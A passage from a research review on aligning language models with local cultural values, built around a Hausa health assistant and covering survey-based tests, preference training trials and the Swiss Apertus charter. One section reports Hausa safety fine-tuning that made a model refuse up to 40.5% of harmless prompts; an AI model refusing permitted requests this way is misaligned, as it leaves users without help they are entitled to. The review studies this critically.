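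The wording of such a prompt matters a great deal. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, July 2026) compared four versions on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, in 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic in Jordan and English in Kenya. One version only translated the question, one said that the user came from the country, one told the model to answer as a person from there, and one asked it to predict how such a person would answer.

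The researchers measured the gap between each answer and the actual spread of opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures show how much each prompt reduced that gap compared with a plain English question, so a negative figure means that the prompt made the match worse:

| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as a person from the country | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
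| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models, but it reduced GPT-5.4's gap by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the gap can't be closed, because the model gives one answer while a country's people give several. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions, so its result is less certain. The gains were largest on subjects like religion and gender roles, while trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult.

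A model that predicts Jordanian answers well knows Jordanian values but may not express them. The Hausa assistant is closest to the second version, where the model knows where the user lives but nobody has asked it to play a part. In that version, GPT-5.4's answers moved by an average of 0.166 from its plain English ones, but the gap with local opinion shrank by only 0.007. A group that tested its model with prediction questions could easily overestimate how well it would suit the mothers who use it.

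### When a better average hides disagreement

Training on a population's survey answers can raise a model's alignment score while making its answers more uniform. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, September 2026) tested this on six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model was fine-tuned on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria. The models then answered 31 questions in the role of other respondents, whose country, age, education and other details appeared in the prompt.

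Fine-tuning raised alignment scores by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The researchers also measured how much answers differed between people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9 on this diversity measure, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards. On a question about trusting people of other nationalities, 54% of respondents chose "Trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models gave the same, less trusting answer every time.

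An alignment score based on matching individual answers rewards a model for always giving the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of Hausa families want the assistant to defer to the grandmother and 40% want it to support the mother's independence. A model that always defers to the grandmother matches a randomly chosen family's preference 60% of the time. A model that defers to her in 60% of its answers and supports the mother in the other 40% matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

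The human figure of 37.9 is not a fair target, however, because people differ in ways that their age, sex and education cannot predict. Even an excellent model would therefore give less varied answers. The experiment also used one model for all 14 countries and only supervised fine-tuning, so DPO on one community's labels might give different results. Still, the models lost much of the variety they already had, which reduced their alignment with some people. For one Nigerian profile, a Qwen model's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

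Models can understate the differences between countries even without this training. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' portrayals of different countries score close together, near the middle of almost every scale.

### What changes with the language of the prompt

Most of these tests used English, and a model may behave differently in Hausa. Evidence is mixed on whether using a local language brings a model's answers closer to those of its speakers. Liu and colleagues found that it helped in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, using Chinese raised the models' average score from 0.812 to 0.837, about as much as telling them in English to answer as a Chinese person. Wedgwood and colleagues found that language alone made the match slightly worse for three of their four models. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages and supplied worked examples,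 which may explain the difference.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) examined longer texts instead of survey answers. Eleven models wrote about 14 political topics in 16 languages, of which Swahili was the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten that were meant to be neutral. A simple classifier learned to separate the model's passages for and against the position, then placed the neutral passages on a scale between them. For example, a "neutral" Swahili report on gender policies scored above zero if it resembled the model's arguments in favour.

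Language explained 62% of the systematic variation, about five times as much as the choice of model, which explained 12%. But only 12% of the total variation was systematic. The other 88% came from differences among the ten prompts within each combination, such as whether they asked for a news article or an editorial. Language therefore explained about 7% of the total variation.

The language pattern was similar across companies. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern with a correlation of 0.61. So a community can't avoid the effect by switching suppliers, although some of the effect may come from the translated phrases that all the prompts shared. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the pattern matched the speakers' cultural values no better than chance. Writing to a model in Swahili changes what it treats as neutral, but doesn't reliably bring it closer to Swahili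 speakers' views.

Health advice can also depend on language. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated depression as more severe and were more likely to suggest a therapist when given the same information in English instead of Chinese. This fits an earlier finding about people's attitudes, so in some cases changing the language shifts a model's answers in a way that resembles differences among people.

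### Which claims about Western values hold up

The best-supported claim is that models questioned in English, with no country named, lean towards self-expression values. This was true of all five of OpenAI's models and all ten that Nguyen and Ahmad could place. The lean also appeared when 21 models wrote ordinary replies to everyday requests, so the survey format alone cannot explain it. Using a different method, Liu and colleagues found that models match American opinion better than Egyptian opinion, which also supports this claim.

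The evidence for a secular lean is weaker. The 21 models leaned secular in their everyday replies, but positions on that axis of the map vary widely between models and between sizes of the same model. A claim that a model "is" Finnish, or is more traditional than a rival, is credible only if the difference holds when wording and tone change. Researchers also cannot infer a model's values from its developer's nationality.

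Calling the lean "English-centred" is a claim about its cause, which these tests can't establish. English training text, preference labels and the English wording of the tests could each produce the same lean. Testing in other languages would help rule out the wording, but such tests have so far covered few African languages.

### What a community could measure instead

The Hausa group could not predict from even a perfect survey result how its assistant will speak to a mother. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows that people's survey answers only weakly predict their own choices in specific situations. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in value questionnaires, then ranked the values that mattered in situations they had chosen as realistic and culturally important. Predictions from the questionnaires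 about which of two values a person would rank higher were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model translated the rankings into the questionnaire's categories, which probably added some error.

The priorities also changed with the subject. Conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but below it in questions about personal life choices. A family might value obedience in general and still want a mother to decide how she feeds her baby.

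The group would learn more from the assistant's own answers to realistic messages in Hausa. It should word each message in several ways, since wording accounted for most of the variation in Amayuelas and colleagues' study. In that study, ten passages gave reliable patterns across all the models and languages, but not for any single combination of model, language and topic. The group has one model and one language, so it would need more than ten answers on each subject it cares about.

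Hausa speakers should judge these answers without knowing which model wrote them. They could answer separate questions about whether the advice is accurate, whether the Hausa sounds natural, and whether the reply treats the grandmother properly. Asking only which answer is better would not be enough. When Yao and colleagues examined the reasons that people in the PRISM dataset gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial topics, only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. The raters would also need to know whether to give their own opinion or what they think the community expects, because Yao and colleagues found that the two differ.

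The group should then report the spread of opinions as well as the average. An average score of 3 out of 5 can mean that every rater found the answer acceptable, or that half loved it and half hated it. If raters are split, more training towards the average won't help. Choosing between the two kinds of reply at random wouldn't help either, even in exact proportion to the community's split, because many mothers would still get the reply they didn't want. The assistant would do better to ask the mother how she wants to handle the conversation, or to offer her both approaches.

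## Trials of training on local preferences

Four recent projects come closer to the Hausa group's plan than the experiments described so far. Each trained open models on material that local people judged, corrected or helped to choose. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) covers Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Hausa safety dataset, HausaSafeLM. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a survey of Sri Lankans' values, and *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025) adapts English data for ten Indian languages.

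Local people did different parts of the work in each project:

| Project | Prompts | Answers | Labels | Verdict on the tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Mostly native speakers | Nine language models | Native speakers | GPT-4o |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | An English dataset, in machine translation | The same English dataset | The same English dataset | Gemini |
| Muthugala and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini, from Sri Lankan news | GPT-5 Mini | No preference labels; 205 survey respondents endorsed the values | An answer key that Sri Lankans checked, and three native speakers |
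| Rachamalla and colleagues | English datasets and a language model, with local editing | English datasets and a language model, with local editing | 50 in-house annotators curated the data | A language model |

### Native judgements of cultural answers

Guo and colleagues collected 3,490 questions, most of them from existing datasets written by native speakers. They translated a few more from English and had native speakers write about 650 new ones on social norms and everyday life, drawing on online posts about culture shock. Nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, answered the questions, and native speakers rated the 31,700 answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators did most of the rating. Additional annotators rated a sample of the answers and agreed closely with them.

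To make preference pairs, the team matched the highest-rated answer to each training question with the lowest-rated one. It then ran DPO on four small models, separately for each language, and tested them on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with answers that people had written. These are the scores before and after training:

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
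|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All 12 scores rose, but only modestly, by an average of 0.38 points. GPT-4o scored its own answers above 8 points for each culture.

GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings, so it was a reasonable judge of this material, but it also wrote some of the candidate answers. The highest-rated answers probably came mostly from the larger models, so the small models may have scored higher partly because they learned to write like GPT-4o.

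The questions mainly test whether a model can identify a culture's norms, not whether it follows them. One question is whether it is appropriate in China to address older people by their first names. Guo and colleagues also left out highly controversial topics, which helps explain why the annotators agreed so well.

### Native data compared with translated data

Guo and colleagues trained the same models on three general preference datasets. Two were translated from English. UltraFeedback uses GPT-4's ratings, and OpenOrca always ranks GPT-4's answer above Llama's. For the third, HelpSteer3, people labelled text originally written in each language. The team also tried MAPO, a method in which each model wrote its own answers to the CARE questions and a small translation model supplied the preferences.

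Averaged over the four models, the scores changed as follows:

| Training data | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE questions, native speakers' labels | +0.48 | +0.45 | +0.22 |
| CARE questions, automatic labels (MAPO) | +0.30 | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | +0.08 | +0.34 | Not tested |
| OpenOrca, translated | −0.17 | +0.15 | −0.21 |
| HelpSteer3, native text and human labels | −0.25 | Not tested | −0.04 |

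The native cultural data did best in every language, but the margin varied widely. Translated UltraFeedback produced three quarters of the native data's gain in Arabic, but only about a sixth in Chinese.

Training on HelpSteer3, which has native text and human labels but general questions, lowered the average score in both languages. This suggests that native text and human labels are not enough by themselves. The subject of the questions seems to matter at least as much as who labels the answers. MAPO is further evidence for this, because it used the cultural questions without the native labels and still achieved about 70% of the average gain, although it also used different candidate answers, so the comparison isn't exact.

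CARE's training and test questions came from the same collection, which gave it a clear advantage over the general datasets. Guo and colleagues therefore also used two outside benchmarks of cultural knowledge. Training on CARE improved most results on those too, but not on the Arabic part of one benchmark.

Guo and colleagues describe the general datasets as 3 to 17 times larger than CARE. This is true of the translated Arabic and Japanese sets, but the translated Chinese sets had only 1,700 and 2,000 pairs, compared with CARE's 1,513 training questions. HelpSteer3 was smaller than CARE in both languages where it was used, so size can't explain why it did badly. The Chinese results show that native data can do better than a similar amount of translated data, which is a weaker claim than that it can do better than a much larger amount.

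The result most relevant to the Hausa group's budget is that training on only a quarter of the Chinese pairs, or roughly 380, improved the models' scores, especially those of the smaller models. Adding the rest improved them further. Guo and colleagues report a 74% improvement from a quarter of the data but don't name the model. The largest improvement in the main experiment, which used all the data, was 29%. The 74% may therefore refer to a much smaller model with a low starting score, or it may mean that a quarter of the data produced 74% of the full gain.

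### What the labels could not supply

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps models that already know something about a culture and does little for those that don't. Across the 12 combinations of model and language, however, starting scores and gains had a correlation of only about 0.1. Mistral fits the conclusion, since it started with the lowest average score and gained the least, but Llama had the second-lowest average and gained the most.

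The differences between question types better support the idea that labels can't supply missing knowledge. On average, scores rose by about 0.6 points for everyday common sense, 0.5 for opinions and 0.4 for social norms, but only 0.3 for cultural entities, such as particular foods and places, and 0.2 for proverbs, slang and other aspects of language. Preference labels can teach a model to give more suitable answers from what it has already learned, but a few hundred labels contain very few new facts.

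Training on more text had a much larger effect. Guo and colleagues also tested the Swallow models, which are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text and instructions. These are the scores on the Japanese questions:

| Model | Original | With CARE labels | With Japanese text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
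| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

The Japanese training added between 1.1 and 3.1 points, and the labels then added 0.1 to 0.4. With both, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored higher than the original Llama with 70 billion parameters, at 5.82. Only Mistral gained more from the labels after the additional Japanese training than before it. This is some evidence, from a single model, that very weak models need more text before labels can help.

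A community may still know things that are hard to find in text. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which questions they could answer without looking anything up. The speakers said they could answer 87% to 100% of the questions about social norms and common sense, but 17% of those about Japanese entities. Google searches had the opposite weakness and seldom returned good answers about norms. The Hausa group should therefore spend its members' time on how families behave and speak to one another, and take facts about places or history from reference works.

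### Safety training in Hausa

Lemofouet and colleagues began with PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset in which each prompt has two answers and safety labels. They removed four categories of harm that they considered less relevant to Hausa speakers, including privacy violations and copyright, and used Google Translate to translate 10,000 examples into Hausa. Editors then fixed the grammar in 3,000 of the translations, restored harmful meanings that the translation had softened, adjusted the level of formality, and replaced Western organizations and scenarios with local ones. The other 7,000 translations were not edited.

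The editors improved the Hausa, but the labels were still borrowed from the English dataset.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the safe answers, using either the 3,000 corrected examples or all 10,000, and then ran DPO on each version. It tested the models on 500 harmful prompts and on 200 harmless ones that native speakers had written. Gemini was the only judge. In the table, helpfulness and language quality run from 0 to 1, and a middling answer scores 0.5.

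| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Quality of Hausa, harmful prompts | Quality of Hausa, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

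All five models, including the untuned one, had a perfect refusal rate on harmful prompts. But Gemini rated 96.2% of the untuned model's refusals as poor Hausa, and some were not refusals at all. When asked how to steal candles from Bath & Body Works, an American shop, the untuned model gave a muddled description of the shop. This counted as a refusal because Gemini was told to treat any harmless answer as safe. Lemofouet and colleagues rightly conclude that a model can look safe simply because it writes the language too badly to be dangerous.

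Fine-tuning made the refusals more fluent, but it also made the model refuse many harmless requests. DPO reduced those false refusals but also lowered the quality of the Hausa. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the drop in quality to the DPO loss, which does not directly train the model to write well.

A simpler explanation may be that Lemofouet and colleagues accidentally applied the DPO changes to the untuned model instead of the fine-tuned one. DPO normally keeps a model close to its starting point, which should have been the fine-tuned model. But after DPO, the models scored almost the same as the untuned model on every measure. In the paper's printed examples, they also repeat some of the untuned model's odd phrases and, like it, answer one Hausa question in Chinese.

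However, DPO can do real damage in languages a model knows poorly. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO after fine-tuning improved results in better-resourced languages but could worsen them in low-resource ones, and attributes the decline to unstable training. Someone would need to repeat the Hausa experiment to find out which explanation is right.

Gemini's ratings are another weakness. One harmless prompt asked what *dahu* is. According to the native speaker's answer, it is a Hausa food made from millet. The model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples described an organization that looks after animals, and Gemini rated the answer helpful and its Hausa high quality. It gave the same ratings to an answer that invented a name for the emir of Kano. The fine-tuned models may therefore be less helpful than the table suggests, and even in the table none scored above 0.26.

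Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples improved the fine-tuned model on every measure that had room to improve. This is encouraging for a group that can't correct every example. But the team never trained a model on uncorrected examples alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the corrections helped.

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) trained a Norwegian model on its own answers instead of translated ones, so that its writing would not read like a translation. Native speakers found its writing more fluent than that of models fine-tuned on machine translations or on several languages, even though the reward model that guided the training was not fluent in Norwegian. The method requires a model that can already write the language reasonably well, which Qwen2.5 7B could not do in Hausa.

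### Sri Lankan values

Muthugala and colleagues asked 205 people about 51 possible values in an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They kept the 40 values that more than half endorsed. Some of the results are hard to believe. Only 32% endorsed peace and only 8% endorsed opposition to corruption, so the team dropped both. The team noticed that respondents could reject "political freedom" by name but support it in a concrete situation, and wording probably distorted other answers too.

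GPT-5 Mini matched English-language news reports from Sri Lanka to the 40 values and turned them into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how the situation supported a value. The team translated them into Sinhala with Google Translate. Three Sri Lankan annotators checked samples of 100 and mostly agreed with one another. The team then fine-tuned three open models on this material and on general Sinhala instructions. The training data had no preference pairs, so the project tests imitation of a large model's explanations of local values.

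The main test had 1,000 questions, each with two statements. The model had to say whether the first, the second, both or neither was justifiable. Sri Lankan students checked the questions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | English before | English after | Sinhala before | Sinhala after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all parameters trained | 72.9% | 92.5% | 49.1% | 80.1% |
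| Qwen3.5 4B, low-rank adaptation | 72.9% | 73.9% | 49.1% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, low-rank adaptation | 72.6% | 73.6% | 56.3% | 73.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, low-rank adaptation | 81.3% | 73.0% | 65.5% | 40.8% |

Some of these scores are weak evidence about values. The fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of about 74% in English, but it was probably giving the same answer to almost every question. Its macro-F1, a second measure that the team reports, was 0.21. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the four possible answers, giving each equal weight however often it is correct. If one answer is correct for 74% of the questions and a model always gives it, the model's F1 score is 2 × 0.74 / (1 + 0.74), or 0.85, for that answer and zero for the other three, which also averages 0.21.

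Its improvement in Sinhala has a similar explanation. The model learned to follow the answer format, with no sign of better judgement. Before training, 25.5% of its Sinhala outputs were not one of the four permitted answers, and about 76% of the valid ones were correct. After training, nearly all its outputs were valid, and about 75% of those were correct. The 4-billion-parameter model did improve when all its parameters were trained, reaching a macro-F1 of at least 0.84 in English. Even so, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% across the two languages without this training.

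Three native speakers also rated the models' written explanations for 100 test cases on a scale of 1 to 10. In Sinhala, the average rose after training from 2.7 to 6.7 for the fully trained Qwen model and from 1.8 to 5.4 for Aya, even though Aya's accuracy on the multiple-choice test fell by 25 points. For the explanations, the models were given the value in advance and had to explain how the situation supported it. A model can learn to do that well without getting better at deciding which value should guide its advice.

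### Edited English data for ten Indian languages

Rachamalla and colleagues at Krutrim AI, an Indian company, built Pragyaan-Align, a dataset of 100,000 preference examples divided equally among ten languages. They took prompts from English datasets or had a language model write new ones based on them. A language model translated the text, and the company's annotators corrected it and could adapt it to India. For example, if a user asks for a herb to grow at home, the answer in an English dataset might be thyme, while an Indian user would expect holy basil or curry leaves.

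The editing was necessary. Annotators rated the grammar in a sample of the raw translations at about 3.6 out of 5 in Hindi, Telugu and Punjabi.

The team ran DPO on two models and had a language model score their answers before and after against reference answers:

| Model | Better after DPO | Worse after DPO | Draw | Both answers poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim 2 12B | 31.7% | 29.9% | 28.6% | 9.8% |
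| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 27.9% | 11.0% |

Rachamalla and colleagues report a success rate of just over 60% for both models, but they count draws as successes, which makes the effect look larger than it is. When draws and cases where both answers were poor are excluded, Krutrim's tuned version won 51% of the remaining comparisons and Llama's won 57%. The 100,000 examples made almost no measurable difference to Krutrim, which was built for Indian languages. Llama may have gained more because the data mostly taught general skill in these languages, which Krutrim already had.

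The trial doesn't show whether the local adaptations had any effect. Finding out would require training another model on the same examples without the adaptations and asking Indian users which version they preferred.

### The full process

A limited search found no study that carries out every step of the Hausa group's plan, from collecting local labels and using a small annotator to having native speakers judge a larger model. Several studies complete two or three of these steps.

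*SAGA* (2026) replaces human labels with an automatic reward in Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian. A parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, scores the model's own answers for grammar, and a second measure rewards varied vocabulary. DPO then uses only pairs of answers whose rewards differ enough. Native speakers confirmed that the writing improved. This could be a cheap way to improve an assistant's grammar in a language with a good parser, but a parser does not measure whether an answer is respectful or rude.

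Galatolo and Beloucif used small models as annotators but did not test them against a local community's judgments. Their probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, predicted people's preferences with 65% to 69% accuracy in seven languages, including Russian and Chinese. In African languages, the researchers tested only sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. Accuracy was above 70% in most of these languages and 58% to 60% in Amharic. Sentiment is much easier to label than a preference between two polite answers to a mother.

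CARE contains most of what researchers would need to test the missing steps. Nine rated answers to a question can form 36 pairs, so the 644 Arabic training questions offer about 23,000 pairs, minus ties. A team could train a small annotator on 500 of these pairs, have it label pairs from questions it hadn't seen, and check its labels against the native speakers' ratings to see how often it was right. The team could then train one target model on the annotator's labels and another on the native speakers' own, and ask Arabic speakers to compare the two without knowing which was which. To find out whether the method also works for disputed norms, the team would have to add the kind of questions Guo and colleagues left out.

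## Who decides which local norms a model is taught

Guo and colleagues left the most disputed norms out of CARE, so they seldom had to choose between members of a culture who disagreed, but the Hausa group would have to. That choice matters more with a small annotator model, because the model copies the preferences of whoever supplied the first 500 labels into thousands more.

### A charter for a Swiss model

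One of the best-documented attempts to give a language model a country's values comes from Switzerland. In September 2025, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch and published the weights, data and code.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) point out in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* that ready-made preference datasets and reward models do not account for the values of a particular population. For controversial topics, they therefore wrote the Swiss AI Charter, whose 11 articles cover matters such as preventing harm, respecting autonomy and supporting collective decisions. The charter drew on Swiss traditions including neutrality, consensus-building and multilingualism.

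The team then surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the survey website Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Each person read the articles in random order and said how far chatbots should follow them. On average, 71.8% answered "always" or "definitely" and another 19.0% answered "usually" or "probably", so about 91% agreed. The team reports average agreement of 97.3%, leaving out neutral answers, although the rates it gives for the 11 articles average 96.4%. The published percentages also fit a sample of about 185 people, 88% of whom would be 163, so the table may include respondents who failed an attention check.

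These discrepancies don't change the result that people liked the charter. But they were judging principles such as "writing clear, accurate, and useful responses", which few people anywhere would reject. The team did not ask people outside Switzerland, so the survey can't show that the values are particularly Swiss. When respondents ranked the articles by importance, they put verified facts and sound reasoning first, and collective decision-making, which is closer to a distinctive Swiss tradition, among the lowest.

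The residents also joined after the team had written the charter. They could approve or reject each article but not propose one. In the terms used for the Hausa group, they had a little authority and the researchers had most of it.

### How the charter reaches the model

To train a model on a charter, researchers must first turn the charter into scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as the judge. They gave it the whole charter, a question and an answer, and instructed it to rate the answer from 1 to 9 without explaining. They then averaged the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if the judge assigns a probability of 20% to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 7.1. The judge also compared the top five answers to each question directly to settle their order.

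The training method, quantile reward policy optimization, uses an answer's rank instead of its raw score. Apertus writes ten reference answers to the question, and *R* is the share of them that score no higher than the answer in question. Training then pushes the answer's probability towards a target:

$$\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{R}{\beta} - \ln Z, \qquad Z = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

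As in DPO, π_ref is the model before this stage and β controls how far training may move it. The team adjusted β for the length of each answer, and it averaged about 0.03. At that value, the target is for an answer that matches or beats all ten references to become 33 times as likely as before. An answer that matches or beats nine should become 1.2 times as likely, and one that matches or beats only eight should become about 24 times less likely. Real training only partly reaches these targets. Even so, the judge's fine distinctions among the best answers matter a great deal, and a two-page charter gives it the least guidance there.

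The charter leaves the judge much room to choose between the two answers to the Hausa mother. Article 8, on autonomy and personal boundaries, seems to favour answer B, which says the decision is hers alone. Article 3, on respectful communication, and Article 7, on collective decisions, seem to favour answer A. Article 5 covers conflicts between values, but it calls for openness about trade-offs and does not specify which value should take priority. Swiss researchers wrote all four articles, and Alibaba's model, as the judge, would pick the answer.

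The counterfactual test from the first section would separate the charter's influence from the judge's. To test the charter, the team could rewrite Article 8 to put family agreement ahead of individual choice and have Qwen score the same answers again. To test the judge, it could keep the charter and replace Qwen with, say, a Mistral model. In the check they describe, Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead had Qwen3-32B make a good answer progressively worse, then tested whether the same model's scores fell. This shows that the judge can detect declining quality, but not that it interprets the charter as Swiss residents would.

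For uncontroversial topics, the team used a ready-made reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The finished model therefore learned from an American company's base model on some subjects and a Chinese company's on others.

### What changed in Apertus 1.5

The second version came out in July 2026. The charter is now called the Apertus Charter, and according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the new models follow it more closely.

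*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a charter stage in which the judge no longer gives a score. Apertus answers a prompt, and a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-27B, reads the answer alongside the charter and writes advice on improving it. Apertus then recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer with the advice added to the prompt. Tokens that fit the advice badly become less likely. Training moves Apertus towards these new probabilities without the advice in the prompt, so that it behaves as if it had received the advice.

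The team also tried having Apertus write the advice itself, which is close to the test of swapping the judge. Self-criticism improved adherence to the charter, with a win rate of 73.2% compared with 67.4% for Qwen's advice. But it lowered mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team kept Qwen. That was a reasonable engineering decision, but it was also a decision about authority, because the team put avoiding a small loss in mathematics ahead of following the project's own charter more closely.

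Self-criticism would not have removed Alibaba's influence, because the company's Qwen models had already been used in earlier training. In the previous stage, Qwen3.6-27B judged the helpfulness of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to about 243,000 prompts. That model's larger counterpart first trained on a fixed set of preference pairs, with answers from 24 models and scores from Qwen3-235B. Qwen models wrote about 76% of the preferred answers. Qwen3-235B alone wrote 21.6%, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers.

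The team dropped the charter stage from the released 70-billion-parameter model after early runs made the model worse at mathematics, a problem it later traced to a configuration error. Even so, preference training raised this model's charter-alignment score by 21.3 points, using only a Qwen judge's ratings of general qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Much of what the score measures must therefore be qualities that both the charter and an ordinary Qwen judge favor. When the team later reran the charter stage with the error fixed, the stage added only 2.4%.

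According to slides from CSCS (2026), the developers train Apertus's behaviour "without direct human feedback". Hernández-Cano and colleagues planned to open the charter to a "democratized process" with other institutions and communities. In September 2026, the team took a smaller step by agreeing to receive feedback that users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, choose to share (Netzwoche, *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen*, 2026). This feedback can reveal complaints that a survey of principles would miss, but it comes only from people who chose to use Lumo and then chose to respond.

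The strongest democratic feature of Apertus may be that others can repeat the work with different values. The charter stage for the smaller model took two hours on 128 graphics processors, which would cost $768 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The Hausa group could write its own charter, have its members vote on it and run the same stage without collecting preference labels. It would still need a judge that reads Hausa well and interprets the charter as the families do, so its 500 labels might be most useful for checking the judge.

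### Who the labellers are

CARE relied mainly on two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators. Agreement among so few people is weak evidence of how a population views a disputed norm. If 30% of a population holds a minority view, two people chosen at random will both hold the majority view 49% of the time, and five people will all hold it 17% of the time. Paid annotators are also not a random sample, and "Arab" covers people in more than 20 countries.

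Adding annotators helps only if they come from different parts of society. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, examined which Europeans today's commercial models resemble. They used the European Social Survey, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put its questions about values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, asking each question 20 times in English and keeping the most common answer. For each person and question, they calculated:

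$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

Here *R* is the number of answer options. On a five-point question, a person who is one step away from the model gets 0.8.

The models' answers were closer to those of people who were richer, more educated or less religious. People who found it easiest to live on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest. Muslims scored 0.035 below average, the lowest of any social group in the study. A gap of 0.035 is small on any one question, less than a fifth of a step on a five-point scale, but it is an average over dozens of questions.

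Country mattered more than any other single variable. Swedes, the closest to the models, scored 0.09 higher than Bulgarians, the furthest away. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to match on age, education, religion and other characteristics, the differences between countries barely shrank. For each model, country alone explained at least as much of the variation in individual scores as all 15 social variables together, and country and the social variables combined explained considerably more.

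That supports treating nationality as meaningful, but the result depends on the questions. On 21 questions about personal values, such as how much respondents resembled a person described to them, country explained much less for most models, often less than the social variables did. Country may matter more for opinions on public issues because people in a country share politics and news media. Norms about how to speak to a grandmother are probably closer to personal values, although the survey did not ask about them and covered no African country.

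The Hausa group's labellers could differ in the same way. Its health workers have more formal education than many of the families they visit, and they are easier to recruit. Suppose 40% of the health workers and 70% of the families prefer answer A. If the health workers supply 400 of the 500 labels, A gets 160 labels from them and 70 from the families, or 46% of the total. The annotator would learn to choose B, even though most families prefer A. Recording who gave each label takes little effort, and it would let the group find this problem and give the families' labels more weight.

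### Local norms and the people who dissent from them

One argument for following local norms is that no model is neutral. Even if no community has adjusted a model, its answers still reflect preferences that its users had no say in. Local people also bear the consequences of bad advice. A mother who repeats answer B to her mother-in-law may damage a relationship she depends on for childcare, a risk that an engineer elsewhere would probably not consider.

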